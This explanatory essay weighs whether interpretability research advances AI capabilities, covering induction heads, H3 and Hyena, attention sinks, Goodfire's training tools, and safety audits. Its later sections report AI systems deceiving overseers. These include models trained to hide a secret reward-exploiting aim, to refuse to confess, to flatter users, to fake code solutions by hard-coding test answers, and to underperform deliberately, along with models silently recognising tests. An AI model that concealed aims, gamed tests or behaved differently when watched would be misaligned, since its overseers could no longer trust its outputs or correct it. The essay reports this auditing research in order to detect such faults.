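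They recommend publishing in stages. A researcher with a finding that might greatly improve capabilities would first send it privately to a few trusted people. The researcher could then share it more widely on a forum where many readers care about alignment, then as a preprint, and finally at a conference. Findings unlikely to improve capabilities much could go straight to a wide audience. This policy suits the case where capability gains start late, because it keeps most current work open and restricts the results most likely to lie beyond the threshold. But researchers can't fully control the stages, or withdraw an idea once others have read it. Nanda's grokking work, for example, spread widely among academics after his thread about it went viral.

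Soares would share findings that could advance capabilities only within a closed network spanning several organisations. A reply to his post suggested that this might require confidentiality agreements, lists of trusted people and organisations, and perhaps a forum off the public internet. *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* compares such findings to the smallpox samples that a few highly secure laboratories still keep. Guest and colleagues report that the UK's AI Safety Institute and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, expressed some intention to help with this kind of sharing. Guest and colleagues also think that secrecy will often be the wrong choice, because it makes findings harder to check and build on.

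The late-capability case gives a rough estimate of how much time secrecy could gain or lose. Suppose open research would reach *p* = 1, for a net loss of 0.5 years, while a closed network would reach only 0.7 in the same time. If secrecy cut the growth of *c* above the threshold from 5 to 1 per unit of progress, the network would gain 1.2 years (1.4 − 0.2), slightly more than the 1.0 gained by stopping at the threshold. If leaks limited the cut to 3 per unit, the network would gain only 0.8 years, and stopping would be better. If there were no capability gains to prevent, open research would gain 2.0 years and the network 1.4, so secrecy would lose 0.6 years.

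The slowdown depends on what kind of progress interpretability needs. As 1a3orn pointed out, a small group might be able to keep a single big insight to itself without much harm. Secrecy would do much more harm to a tool that improves through the complaints and corrections of thousands of users. *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* says that secrets quickly lose their value and that unpublished research has only niche uses, though more of them as companies get close to superintelligence.

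In another reply to Soares, a commenter warned that if researchers who worry about capabilities stop sharing their work, the fastest progress may come from teams that worry less. Deciding whom to admit to a closed network would also be hard. Commenters on Hobbhahn and Chan's post noted that Anthropic, then the largest publisher of interpretability research, also built more capable models, but they disagreed about how independent its interpretability team was of that goal. If such a company kept a finding from its rivals but let its own engineers use it, the finding would still bring dangerous capability closer.

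Researchers can avoid some of these drawbacks by choosing different projects. Nanda and Casper said in 2023 that work too dangerous to publish is often not worth doing. *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* suggests studying an AI's values rather than its plans, because developers could use what they learn about its plans to make it plan better. It also favors explanations for humans over explanations that an AI could use to improve itself. If cautious researchers left the riskier topics, commercial researchers might continue the work less carefully. The post suggests, however, that there are probably already so many commercial researchers that the departures would make little difference.

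## Cases in which interpretability findings were used to improve models

In a 2023 online debate about whether interpretability speeds up capabilities, one participant thought the field had helped safety while doing almost nothing to advance capabilities, and asked for a single example of a leading advance that it had decisively influenced. Another participant named Hyena, a new language model design whose creators had credited several interpretability papers, and said it might let models handle much longer texts if it worked as promised.

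A credit in a paper is weak evidence that an interpretability finding improved a model, because researchers cite many things that made little difference to their work. It is better to ask whether the finding shaped the design, whether somebody would have made the same advance anyway, and whether the advance lasted as models grew. It is often possible to check how well rivals did without the finding, though nobody can rerun history without it. If interpretability only brought an advance forward by six months, it reduced the safety margin by at most six months.

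### Induction heads

The work that led to Hyena began with a discovery about transformers, the design behind most language models. A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its attention heads move information between them. For each token, a head gives every earlier token a weight and takes a weighted average of the information stored at those tokens.

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), researchers at Anthropic described induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. If token A was followed by token B earlier in a text and A appears again, an induction head raises the probability of B. For example, after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it makes "sat on the mat" more likely.

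The mechanism needs two heads in different layers. The earlier head adds to each token a record of the token before it, so "sat" carries a record of "cat". At the second "cat", the induction head gives a high weight to any token whose record matches "cat". Here that token is "sat", which the head copies into the prediction.

The Anthropic researchers argued that induction heads do much more than copy text. They thought the heads played a major role in in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a new pattern from its prompt without changing its parameters. Later work supports a version of this. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers disabled all the induction heads in three small models that were learning artificial sequences from their prompts. The two smaller models' performance fell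 to chance, and the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, became much worse. Disabling the same number of other heads made little difference. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, studied a simplified transformer and found that the training time before an induction head appears grows with the square of the input length.

### What H3 took from them

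Attention is expensive for long texts. A head compares each token with every earlier one, so a text of *n* tokens needs a number of comparisons proportional to *n*². State-space models avoid this by reading the text in order and keeping a summary of fixed size, called the state:

*x*ᵢ = *Ax*ᵢ₋₁ + *Bu*ᵢ

*y*ᵢ = *Cx*ᵢ + *Du*ᵢ

Here *u*ᵢ is the input at step *i*, *x*ᵢ is the state, *y*ᵢ is the output, and *A*, *B*, *C* and *D* are tables of parameters. During training, a fast algorithm can compute all the outputs in time proportional to *n* log *n*. But in 2022 state-space models were still clearly worse than transformers at language.

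In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used two small recall tasks to find out why state-space models did worse than attention models at language modeling. In the first, named after induction heads, a special marker appears in a string of 30 tokens and again at the end, and the model has to produce the token that followed the marker the first time. In the second, associative recall, the model sees pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" and then "a", and has to answer "2". Small attention models scored 100% on both tasks. Gated State Spaces, a leading state-space design, scored 6.8% on the induction task, where guessing would give 5%, and 78% on associative recall, where guessing would give 25%.

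Fu and colleagues concluded that state-space models lacked two abilities: remembering the token that came after a particular event, and comparing tokens across a text. They designed a layer called H3 to supply both. It makes three versions of its input, *Q*, *K* and *V*, and combines them as

*Q* ⊙ SSM_diag(SSM_shift(*K*) ⊙ *V*)

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. SSM_shift is a state-space model that remembers the last few tokens, and SSM_diag is one that can hold information for the rest of the text. Suppose the layer has to learn the pair "a 2". When it reaches "2", the output of SSM_shift shows that the previous token was "a", so the inner multiplication lets "2" through to SSM_diag. When "a" appears again, the multiplication by *Q* lets "2" out. H3 scored 100% on the induction task and 99.8% on associative recall.

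The interpretability finding shaped the design. Jimmy Ba, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues had already used associative recall in 2016, but the work on induction heads gave Fu and colleagues a reason to think that recall was what mattered for language.

They then trained models of about 125 million parameters on ordinary web text and measured perplexity, exp(−average of ln *p*), where *p* is the probability a model gave to each actual next token. Lower perplexity is better. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The transformer scored 20.6. The table gives the scores of the two state-space designs, alone and in hybrids that keep two attention layers.

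| Design | No attention | Two attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gated State Spaces | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 21.0 | 19.6 |

On its own, H3 narrowed the gap with the transformer from 3.4 points to 0.4. The H3 hybrid beat the transformer by 1.0, the result that worried people concerned about externalities. But the Gated State Spaces hybrid, which Harsh Mehta and colleagues had proposed earlier in 2022, beat the transformer by 0.8 without H3. Once a model has two attention layers, H3 adds only 0.2, probably because those layers already provide the recall that H3 was designed to supply. Most of the H3 hybrid's gain was therefore available without the insight from induction heads.

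H3 hybrids still outperformed transformers at larger sizes. On the Pile, a large collection of text, the version with 2.7 billion parameters had a lower perplexity (5.4) than GPT-Neo (5.7), a transformer of the same size. A different team trained GPT-Neo, so differences in training may explain part of that gap. At 1.3 billion parameters, the hybrid also generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a transformer, but any state-space design has this advantage. Much of the gain in training speed came from FlashConv, an algorithm that uses graphics chips more efficiently and did not come from interpretability research.

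### Hyena, and what the arithmetic promised

Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023), in *Hyena Hierarchy*, tried to do without attention altogether. Their design, Hyena, repeats H3's pattern of filtering and multiplying a chosen number of times, and H3 is the special case with two repetitions. They tested each version on recall tasks from interpretability research, which they made harder with longer texts and larger vocabularies. With about 131,000 tokens to search, Hyena answered 97.2% of associative recall questions correctly and H3 answered 0.6%.

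They were surprised to find that designs ranked in the same order on these toy tasks as on ordinary text. This may be the most useful thing they got from interpretability, because a designer can reject a bad idea after training a two-layer model, without paying to train a full one.

The excitement about Hyena came from the difference between *n*² and *n* log *n*. For a text of 8,192 tokens, which is 2¹³,

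*n*² / (*n* log₂ *n*) = 67,108,864 / 106,496 ≈ 630.

This ignores constant factors, which matter a great deal. At that length, Poli and colleagues found Hyena only 5 times faster than standard attention and twice as fast as FlashAttention, a highly optimised version. Hyena made poorer use of the hardware, and below about 2,000 tokens it was slower than even standard attention. Its advantage over FlashAttention grew to 100 times at 64,000 tokens, but the formula suggests about 4,000.

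These speeds are for one component, which does only part of a language model's computation. A Hyena model with 355 million parameters matched a transformer's perplexity on texts of about 2,000 tokens with 18% less computation, which the paper rounds to 20%. All of the paper's language models had fewer than a billion parameters.

### Did any of this reach the leading models?

In 2023 Lawrence Chan knew of no advance inspired by interpretability that had reached state-of-the-art models. He cited the Bitter Lesson, Rich Sutton's argument that simple methods with more computing power usually beat designs that build in human insight. Chan thought only a few additions to neural networks had lasted, including attention, better ways to encode a token's position, and connections that let information skip a layer.

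Chan was right about the example offered to the challenger, since pure Hyena models have not replaced transformers. H3 has had more influence. In December 2023, Tri Dao, one of H3's designers, and Albert Gu published Mamba, which simplifies H3's layer and lets the input control what the state keeps. They also tested it on an induction-head task. Companies have since released large models that combine many Mamba-type layers with a few attention layers, including Nvidia's Nemotron-H and IBM's Granite 4.0, both from 2025.

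Other recent hybrids draw less on H3. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next (2025) and Qwen3.5 (2026) and Moonshot's Kimi Linear (2025) have one full attention layer for every three layers of a kind that needs less compute. The design of those three layers comes mainly from research on linear attention, which simplifies the comparison between tokens, and from the delta rule, a method of correcting a stored memory that predates the discovery of induction heads by decades. However, Moonshot's researchers tested their design on an associative recall task, so the practice of checking recall on toy problems has spread further than H3's layer.

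Chan's verdict therefore needs qualifying, because commercial models, some of them large, now use designs descended from one that was partly inspired by an interpretability finding. But the idea of combining a few attention layers with layers that need less compute came before H3, and the H3 paper's results suggest that this idea accounts for most of the benefit. Developers also had a strong reason to look for something that needs less compute than attention on long texts, and anyone who tried would soon have noticed that such models were bad at recall. The finding on induction heads probably saved some months of searching. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the designs of their best models, so nobody outside these companies can say whether those models use anything similar.

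### Attention sinks and a wider definition

Christopher Potts thinks the usual view of interpretability's record is unfair. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* lists H3 and a later design called BASED among the improvements that followed from work on induction heads. It also includes cases from well before and after them.

The oldest case dates from 2013, when Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus developed a way to display which patterns activated each layer of an image model. The displays showed that the first layer of the best model of the time missed some of the detail in its images. Zeiler and Fergus gave that layer smaller, more closely spaced filters and got state-of-the-art results on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. This case answers the 2023 challenge better than Hyena does, because the finding led directly to the change and the resulting model was a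 leading one, though much deeper networks overtook it within about two years.

Potts's most important example is the study of attention sinks and outliers. Attention weights have to add up to 1. If *s*ⱼ is the score that a head gives to token *j*, the weight is

*a*ⱼ = exp(*s*ⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*s*ₖ).

An attention head has to assign its weight to some token even when no token is relevant, and many heads assign it to the first token of the text, whatever that token is. Researchers call such a token an attention sink.

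The discovery had an immediate use. In a long conversation, developers may want to discard the oldest tokens to save memory, but models became nearly useless once the first few were gone. Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues showed in 2023 that keeping just four of them, along with the most recent text, largely solved the problem. A more thorough remedy adds a learned number *b* to the formula:

*a*ⱼ = exp(*s*ⱼ) / (exp(*b*) + Σₖ exp(*s*ₖ)).

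If a head gives three tokens a score of −4 each, the ordinary formula gives each token a third of the weight. With *b* = 0, the three together get about 5%, so the head can in effect ignore all of them. OpenAI built a term of this kind into gpt-oss, the open models it released in August 2025.

Outliers are activations far larger than the rest, and they often occur together with sinks. They make it hard to store a model's numbers at low precision. If most values lie between −1 and 1 but one is 100, 256 evenly spaced levels from −100 to 100 are about 0.8 apart, so nearly all the information in the small values is lost. Engineers who know where the outliers are can store them separately. Vision models had a related problem, because they stored general information in unimportant patches of an image. Adding a few blank tokens, called registers, to hold this information improved the models.

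The work on attention sinks does better than H3 on two parts of the test, because the finding directly shaped the remedies and at least one leading company has adopted one. It is less clear that the improvements depended on an explanation, since engineers who saw a model fail after losing its first tokens could have tried keeping them and found that it worked.

It is also debatable whether this work was interpretability. Potts admits that much of the analysis was ad hoc and relied on intuition and experiment, but he counts it anyway, along with the research that led to better position encodings, one of the lasting additions on Chan's list. That is reasonable, because the researchers explained a model's behaviour from its internal workings, though almost none of them tried to reverse-engineer a whole computation. Under this broad definition, interpretability has clearly improved leading models,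 mostly by making them more efficient or better with long texts. If only mechanistic work counts, the best example is still H3.

Anyone who uses the broad definition to count capability gains should also use it to count safety gains. Interpretability had produced few of either by 2023. One critic in that year's discussion of H3 complained that interpretability had led to as few lasting improvements in alignment as in capabilities, and that more papers had tried to use it for capabilities. The critic could think of only one new alignment method, which steers a model by adding a chosen pattern to its activations. Others in the discussion added a similar method that makes models more truthful, and techniques for editing what a model has stored.

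### Goodfire's "intentional design"

In the cases so far, researchers learned something about models in general and then designed better ones. Since 2026 the start-up Goodfire has promoted a more direct approach, using interpretability tools during training itself. Its *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, published that February, calls this intentional design. Developers currently train a model, test it, adjust the data or the reward, and train again. Goodfire wants them to see what a model is about to learn from each example and choose which parts it keeps.

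The essay's illustration is a model that trains on arithmetic solutions written in the style of a pirate. It gets better at arithmetic and also starts talking like a pirate. To separate the two lessons, Goodfire looks at the gradient, which gives the direction of change that would reduce the model's error. For each feature *k* from a sparse autoencoder, it computes

*c*ₖ = (1/*T*) Σₜ *a*ₖₜ (*d*ₖ · *g*ₜ)

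where *T* is the number of tokens, *a*ₖₜ is the feature's activation at token *t*, *d*ₖ is its direction and *g*ₜ is the gradient there. A large *c*ₖ means that the example would strongly affect that feature. In the illustration, features for pirate speech score highly, but so do features for encouraging language and for phrases that begin with "So".

Deleting the pirate directions from the gradient doesn't work, because the model learns the same thing another way. Goodfire says that other algorithms succeed, and describes its approach as "not fighting backprop" (backpropagation is the procedure that computes the gradient). *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* suggests this might work because training usually takes the easiest route. If there is an acceptable way to do well, an intervention only has to make the unwanted way harder than the acceptable one.

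Goodfire presents intentional design as a way to align models, but also intends it to make them more capable. The company expects to get much more out of the same computing power and to train models on fewer examples. It says it is not trying to build a general superintelligence through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors.

### Training a model to correct its false claims

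In its summary of the paper *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire calls the work its first concrete demonstration of the idea. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce hallucinations, which are false claims that a model presents as fact. They used Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, and about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers.

One probe marks each factual claim in an answer, and another estimates the probability that the claim is false. When the estimate is high enough, the model has to choose, in a separate context, whether to maintain the claim, retract it or correct it. Two more probes then judge whether the retraction or correction deals with the problem. Reinforcement learning rewards good ones, with

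reward = clarity × relevance × probe score.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model with access to web search, had provided the labels for training the probes. But during reinforcement learning, the probes provided the scores, using the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma. The model in training therefore had to raise its score by writing text that the frozen copy represented as a good correction, rather than by rearranging its own activations.

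The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%, so 100 false claims by the original model would become 42. Of the 58 that disappeared, 10 did so because training had made the model itself more accurate, 35 because the system inserted corrections into answers as the model wrote them, which made it more careful in the rest of the answer, and 13 because the corrections repaired claims already made. The model was more careful partly by making fewer factual claims, about 7% fewer in answers with inserted corrections. The same kind of monitoring and corrections reduced hallucinations by roughly 31% when applied to the model without this training, so the training accounts for less than half of the 58% reduction.

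The probes were valuable mainly because they were cheap. They cost about $3,800 to run over the first 300 steps of training, while Prasad and colleagues estimate that Gemini would have cost about $344,000. When the researchers instead asked Gemma to score its own corrections from 1 to 10 and picked the best of 256, the results were nearly 15 percentage points worse than with the probes. The model's activations contained information about its mistakes that was missing from its answers. Many interpretability results lack this kind of comparison between white-box and black-box methods. A weakness is that Gemini graded the final results as well as the training labels, although the researchers also checked samples by hand.

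The 2023 challenger had proposed measuring externalities by recording general capability and safety scores before and after each intervention. This training appears harmless by that measure, since nine of ten general benchmarks moved by a point or less and the tenth, a test of broad knowledge, fell by two. But such benchmarks miss much of what customers would pay for, and a model that makes fewer false claims is a better product.

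*goodfire and training on interpretability* warns that training on an internal signal may make that signal less reliable. Goodfire's chief technology officer calls the evidence so far mixed.

### Probes that find useful training tasks

*Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (Wolf, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used a probe in work aimed at improving the supply of tasks for training AI agents. The probe had no safety purpose. Six of the seven authors work at the company Vmax and the other at Goodfire.

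A model learns little through reinforcement learning from a task that it always solves or always fails, because no attempt is better than the others. Developers therefore want tasks that the current model solves only some of the time. Wolf and colleagues aimed for one to three successes in eight attempts. Developers can train a second model, the generator, to write such tasks, but rewarding it normally requires running the first model, the solver, on every proposed task. One attempt at a software task can take tens of minutes.

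Their method, PROPEL, does most of the solver runs before training the generator. The solver attempts a fixed collection of tasks, and the researchers train a probe to predict whether a task is at the right difficulty from the activations of a frozen copy of the generator. During the generator's training, invalid tasks get a penalty and valid ones get the probe's score, so the solver doesn't need to run. At the end, the researchers run the solver on new tasks to check whether their difficulty is right.

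For coding puzzles, the share of tasks at the right difficulty rose from 10.1% to 20.0% for a solver with 3 billion parameters and from 5.3% to 12.6% for one with 7 billion. The generator also learned to insert bugs into real software for Qwen3.5-27B to repair. The share of these repair tasks at the right difficulty rose from 9.8% to 19.6% in a single training run with a slightly different target.

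For a rough estimate of the benefit, suppose a developer tests every proposed bug with three solver runs. If 9.8% of proposed bugs are useful, finding each useful one takes about 31 runs. At 19.6%, it takes about 15. Labelling the 1,757 examples used to train the probe took at most 5,271 runs, so the method would save that many runs after about 345 useful bugs, ignoring the compute needed to train the generator. A large training programme might need many thousands of useful bugs.

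The generator tended to settle on a narrow range of topics that the probe scored highly. Using several probes and counting only the lowest score reduced this problem, and the share of suitable coding puzzles was still 86% higher than before training. These figures measure the supply of suitable tasks. Doubling that supply makes training cheaper, but it won't necessarily make the solver twice as good or let it learn twice as fast. An ordinary classifier trained on the text of the tasks might also predict their difficulty well enough, in which case interpretability would deserve little of the credit.

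Even so, PROPEL gives a reason to doubt Hobbhahn and Chan's view that probes are relatively safe, because the technique works for any property that a developer can label, including usefulness for training. PROPEL required no deep understanding of the generator, so developers could make this kind of gain before interpretability achieves its more ambitious goals.

### Who is selling the tools

Most of the evidence for interpretability as a training tool comes from people with a financial interest in it. Goodfire raised $150 million in February 2026, the month it published its essay. It now sells a research agent called Silico for $1,000 a month, according to *Thinking in Silico*, The Cognitive Revolution's notes to a podcast interview with Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam. He said individual subscriptions were not making the company much money, but it has contracts worth millions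 of dollars with businesses. Goodfire has published nearly all of its research, he said, so other people can check many of its claims.

Balsam describes the product as AI that can debug other AI, and its early uses include both safety work and general model improvement. At a one-day event, Goodfire's staff used it to build classifiers that flag biological risks and safeguards against cyber misuse. They also used it to remove half the parameters from some models with no reported loss of performance, which makes the models cheaper to run. One outside user edited a model's parameters to rescue a reinforcement learning run that had gone wrong, and the company Prime Intellect is using the product to automate the later stages of training. Goodfire offers grants to AI safety and life science researchers, but its paying customers can use the same tool to build stronger models.

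## Experiments on whether reading a model's internals makes it safer

Researchers can measure how much interpretability adds to safety by deliberately training a fault into a model and seeing who finds it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025). They gave a version of Claude a secret aim and asked four teams that didn't know the aim to investigate the model.

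The model's aim involved reward models, which predict how highly people would rate an answer and supply the reward in much of RLHF. The researchers invented an academic paper listing 52 biases that reward models supposedly share, such as rating recipes higher if they include chocolate and rating answers lower if they advise seeing a doctor. They trained the model on documents about this paper, then trained it to exploit 47 of the biases and hide that it was doing so. An auditor could easily notice the model adding chocolate to recipes, but a team won only if it worked out why.

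The three teams that had the model's parameters and training data succeeded. Between them, they used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), searches of the data and attempts to trick the model into revealing itself. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages, failed.

The winning teams had white-box access, but they also had the training data, which included the documents about the invented paper, so their success can't be credited to white-box access alone. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a later experiment that replaced the teams with AI agents. The agents could succeed when their SAE was trained on the same data as the model, but they failed when its training data left out the documents about the invented paper. The first SAE may therefore have helped mainly as a way to search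 for those documents.

Developers have their own training data, so a better way to search it would be useful. But a dangerous aim might arise even if no training document describes it, and the 2025 auditing game didn't show whether auditors could find such an aim from activations alone.

### Fifty-six faulty models

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared tools on a much wider range of faults. The researchers started with Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and planted 14 faults in copies of it. For example, one copy flatters users, another has a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and a third fakes solutions to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers that the tests expect. They planted each fault in two ways, through documents that describe it or sample conversations that display it. They then trained each model not to confess,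 using a weaker or a stronger method, which made 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

The auditor was an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the model it was investigating, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. A run counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses described the fault. The agent investigated each model 16 times, so each success rate below comes from 896 runs.

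| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Choosing how the answer begins, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box. With the first, the model continues raw text outside the chat format. With the second, it writes the user's side of a conversation. With the third, it finishes an answer whose opening words the auditor chose. The helper model writes many varied prompts and gives the agent all the results. Without the helper, these tools did no better than chat.

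The effect of the five white-box tools varied with how the models had been trained. Among models with the weaker training against confession, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for those that had learned their fault from documents, but made little difference for those that had learned it from conversations. Among models with the stronger training, the tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

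In one group of models, the fault was scepticism of AI regulation. The agent found it in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE, which pointed the agent towards AI governance. Two of the helper-assisted black-box tools did better, each leading the agent to the fault in 15 of 16 runs. Another fault was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. No white-box tool helped the agent find this, but having the model write user messages exposed it in nearly every run, because the invented users kept claiming to work at Anthropic.

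These results probably overstate how well text completion, the best black-box tool, would work on faults that nobody planted. It succeeded in 86.6% of runs on the easiest group of models, which were trained on documents describing the fault. When those models continue raw text, they may reproduce something like those documents. A fault that nobody planted would not come with a written description. On the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession, no tool of either kind improved on chat by more than 2.1 points.

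The results may also understate how much white-box tools could help a better auditor. For the model that faked programming solutions, the SAE found features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general coding questions. Honesty steering, which adds a pattern to the model's activations, often made models confess to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

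Black-box methods do badly on some tasks. Sheshadri and colleagues mention an earlier game in which black-box access was not enough for auditors to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. In another study they cite, an agent that compared a model's activations before and after fine-tuning identified the subject of the training significantly more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. That method requires a copy of the model from before the fault appeared, which a developer would often have.

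### Why a simple probe can beat a sparse autoencoder

SAEs had already disappointed researchers on a more ordinary safety task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained detectors on one set of prompts and tested them on new kinds of jailbreak. Simple linear probes did almost perfectly, and the SAE-based detectors did worse. The researchers had expected a detector built from a few meaningful features to cope better with the change, because it would be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training examples. The result contributed to the team's change of strategy.

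The mathematics shows how this can happen. A linear probe gives an activation vector *h* the score *w* · *h* + *b*, and training chooses the weights *w* and the offset *b* to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. An SAE rewrites the activation as a sum of features plus an error *e*:

*h* = Σₖ *a*ₖ*d*ₖ + *e*

Here *a*ₖ is the strength of feature *k* and *d*ₖ is its direction. The main part of the probe's score therefore splits into

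*w* · *h* = Σₖ *a*ₖ(*w* · *d*ₖ) + *w* · *e*.

The ordinary probe uses both the sum over features and *w* · *e*. A detector limited to a few features loses the rest of the sum, which matters if the SAE has spread harmful intent over dozens of features. A detector that uses every feature still loses *w* · *e*. The SAE learned to reproduce activations in general, without information about which property would matter later. If harmful intent accounts for 1% of the variation in the activations, an SAE could lose all of it and still reproduce the other 99%.

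Other researchers found the same pattern on a wide range of classification tasks. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tested SAEs in conditions where they might be expected to help, such as when there were few examples or some labels were wrong. On average, SAE-based probes did worse than simple ones in every condition. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers say they had wanted SAEs to win. They were misled several times by apparent advantages that disappeared once they compared SAEs with a strong enough simple method.

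These results show that a tool can produce features people understand and still be worse at a practical job. They don't show that activations are useless for safety, since probes read activations too. But a probe can only detect something that a researcher has already thought of and can label. Auditors can't label examples of an aim they don't know about, so they still need a tool that can suggest what to look for. SAEs were supposed to do this, but AuditBench found that they helped very little overall.

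### Turning activations into text

In May 2026 Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a tool that describes activations in ordinary sentences. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation vector *h* and writes a description *z*. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to reproduce the original vector. Training improves both parts by reducing the squared distance between *h* and the reconstruction, *ĥ*. The researchers measure success as

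1 − E‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² / E‖*h* − *h̄*‖²

where E means an average over many activations and *h̄* is the average activation. The score is 0 if the reconstructions are no better than always guessing *h̄*, and 1 if they are perfect. Their NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8, so the descriptions left out between a fifth and two fifths of the variation.

This procedure doesn't reward descriptions for being true or even readable, so the two parts could in principle develop a private code. To make this less likely, the researchers first trained the verbalizer on summaries by another Claude model, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be processing at a given point in a text. When they later paraphrased the NLA's descriptions and translated them into French, the score fell only slightly. Those changes would probably have broken a private code, so the information seems to be in the descriptions'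 ordinary meaning.

The descriptions also contain made-up details. One, for a rhyme about a carrot and a rabbit, quoted a line about wearing a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text. Another, for a passage on Korean history, named a historical source that the passage didn't mention. False claims were common and remained about as common throughout training. Claims were more reliable when they concerned broad themes rather than details, or when they recurred at several nearby tokens. Removing a true claim tended to damage the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true.

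A claim about the model's reasoning is much harder to check than a claim about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. The verbalizer is also a full language model that can make plausible inferences of its own. If it describes the model as suspecting a test, that description may come from the activation or from the verbalizer's inference that a model in this situation would be suspicious. A linear probe is less able to add such inferences because it performs only a simple calculation.

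Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs on the game with the chocolate recipes. The auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and they trained its NLA and SAE on general text that left out the documents about the invented paper. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the agent found the hidden motive in 12% to 15% of runs with an NLA and no access to the training data. Without an NLA it succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. This is good evidence that activations can reveal a hidden aim without a search of the training data, although at least 85% of audits failed. The NLA mainly helped the agent connect a behaviour it had already seen to the motive, and did not help it find significantly more of the odd behaviours. When the agent could search only the early training data, which contained the documents, it often found them almost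 at once, and the NLA added nothing.

NLAs have also helped explain a fault that nobody planted. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language, which users could see without any special tools. The NLA's descriptions mentioned the user's supposed native language long before the model switched to it. This led the researchers to suspect that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, and they found such examples in the data.

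Anthropic's researchers also use NLAs to estimate how often a model recognises that it is being tested without saying so. In a test of destructive behaviour during coding, the descriptions showed signs of recognition in 16% of cases, though the model never mentioned it. For real conversations with users, the figure was below 1%. Nobody can directly observe what the model recognised, so the researchers checked the estimates by changing things that should affect recognition. When they made test prompts more realistic, the measured rate fell or stayed the same, and when they strengthened a pattern in the activations linked to being tested, it rose. The NLA therefore seems to detect something real, but the exact percentages mean little, because a response counted if the description of any of 50 sampled tokens suggested recognition. In a test that tempts the model to commit blackmail, signs of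 recognition appeared less often in the NLA descriptions than in the model's written reasoning.

A developer could also ask the model afterwards whether it had been in a test. The researchers accept that this might work, but they prefer NLAs because the question would give the model a chance to reconsider the evidence, and because a deceptive model might lie. These reasons are sensible, but a direct comparison of the two methods would be more convincing. NLAs also need far more computation than a single question, since they write hundreds of tokens for every activation they describe.

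### Changing the words a model is ready to say

In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, went beyond reading activations and changed them to see what would happen. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, lists the words that an activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later. For each layer, they measured how a tiny change in the activations would affect the final layer, and averaged this over a thousand prompts:

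*J* = E[∂*h*_final / ∂*h*]

Multiplying an activation by *J* estimates its usual effect on the final layer. The model's output step then turns the result into a score for every word in its vocabulary. When the prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", "spider" ranked high in the middle layers, although it appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

The researchers then replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", and the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions that required an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the intended new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. In other experiments, they added a direction, such as the one for "lightning", and asked the model whether it noticed an unusual thought. In most trials, it reported the added concept.

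They also tested whether the effect depended on these word directions or whether any representation of the same concept would do. They split each representation of an intermediate step into a part made of word directions, which held 10% to 15% of the variation, and a remainder. Swapping the first part changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers kept the swap from affecting the word directions further on. These experiments establish that the model uses the word directions when it works out such answers, which a probe can't show by itself.

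A model can do some things without relying on these directions. When the researchers replaced the "Spanish" direction with the "French" one as the model processed a Spanish passage, it named Victor Hugo as a famous author in the passage's language but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The researchers warn that a well-practised harmful habit might also bypass the word directions, and the lens would then miss it.

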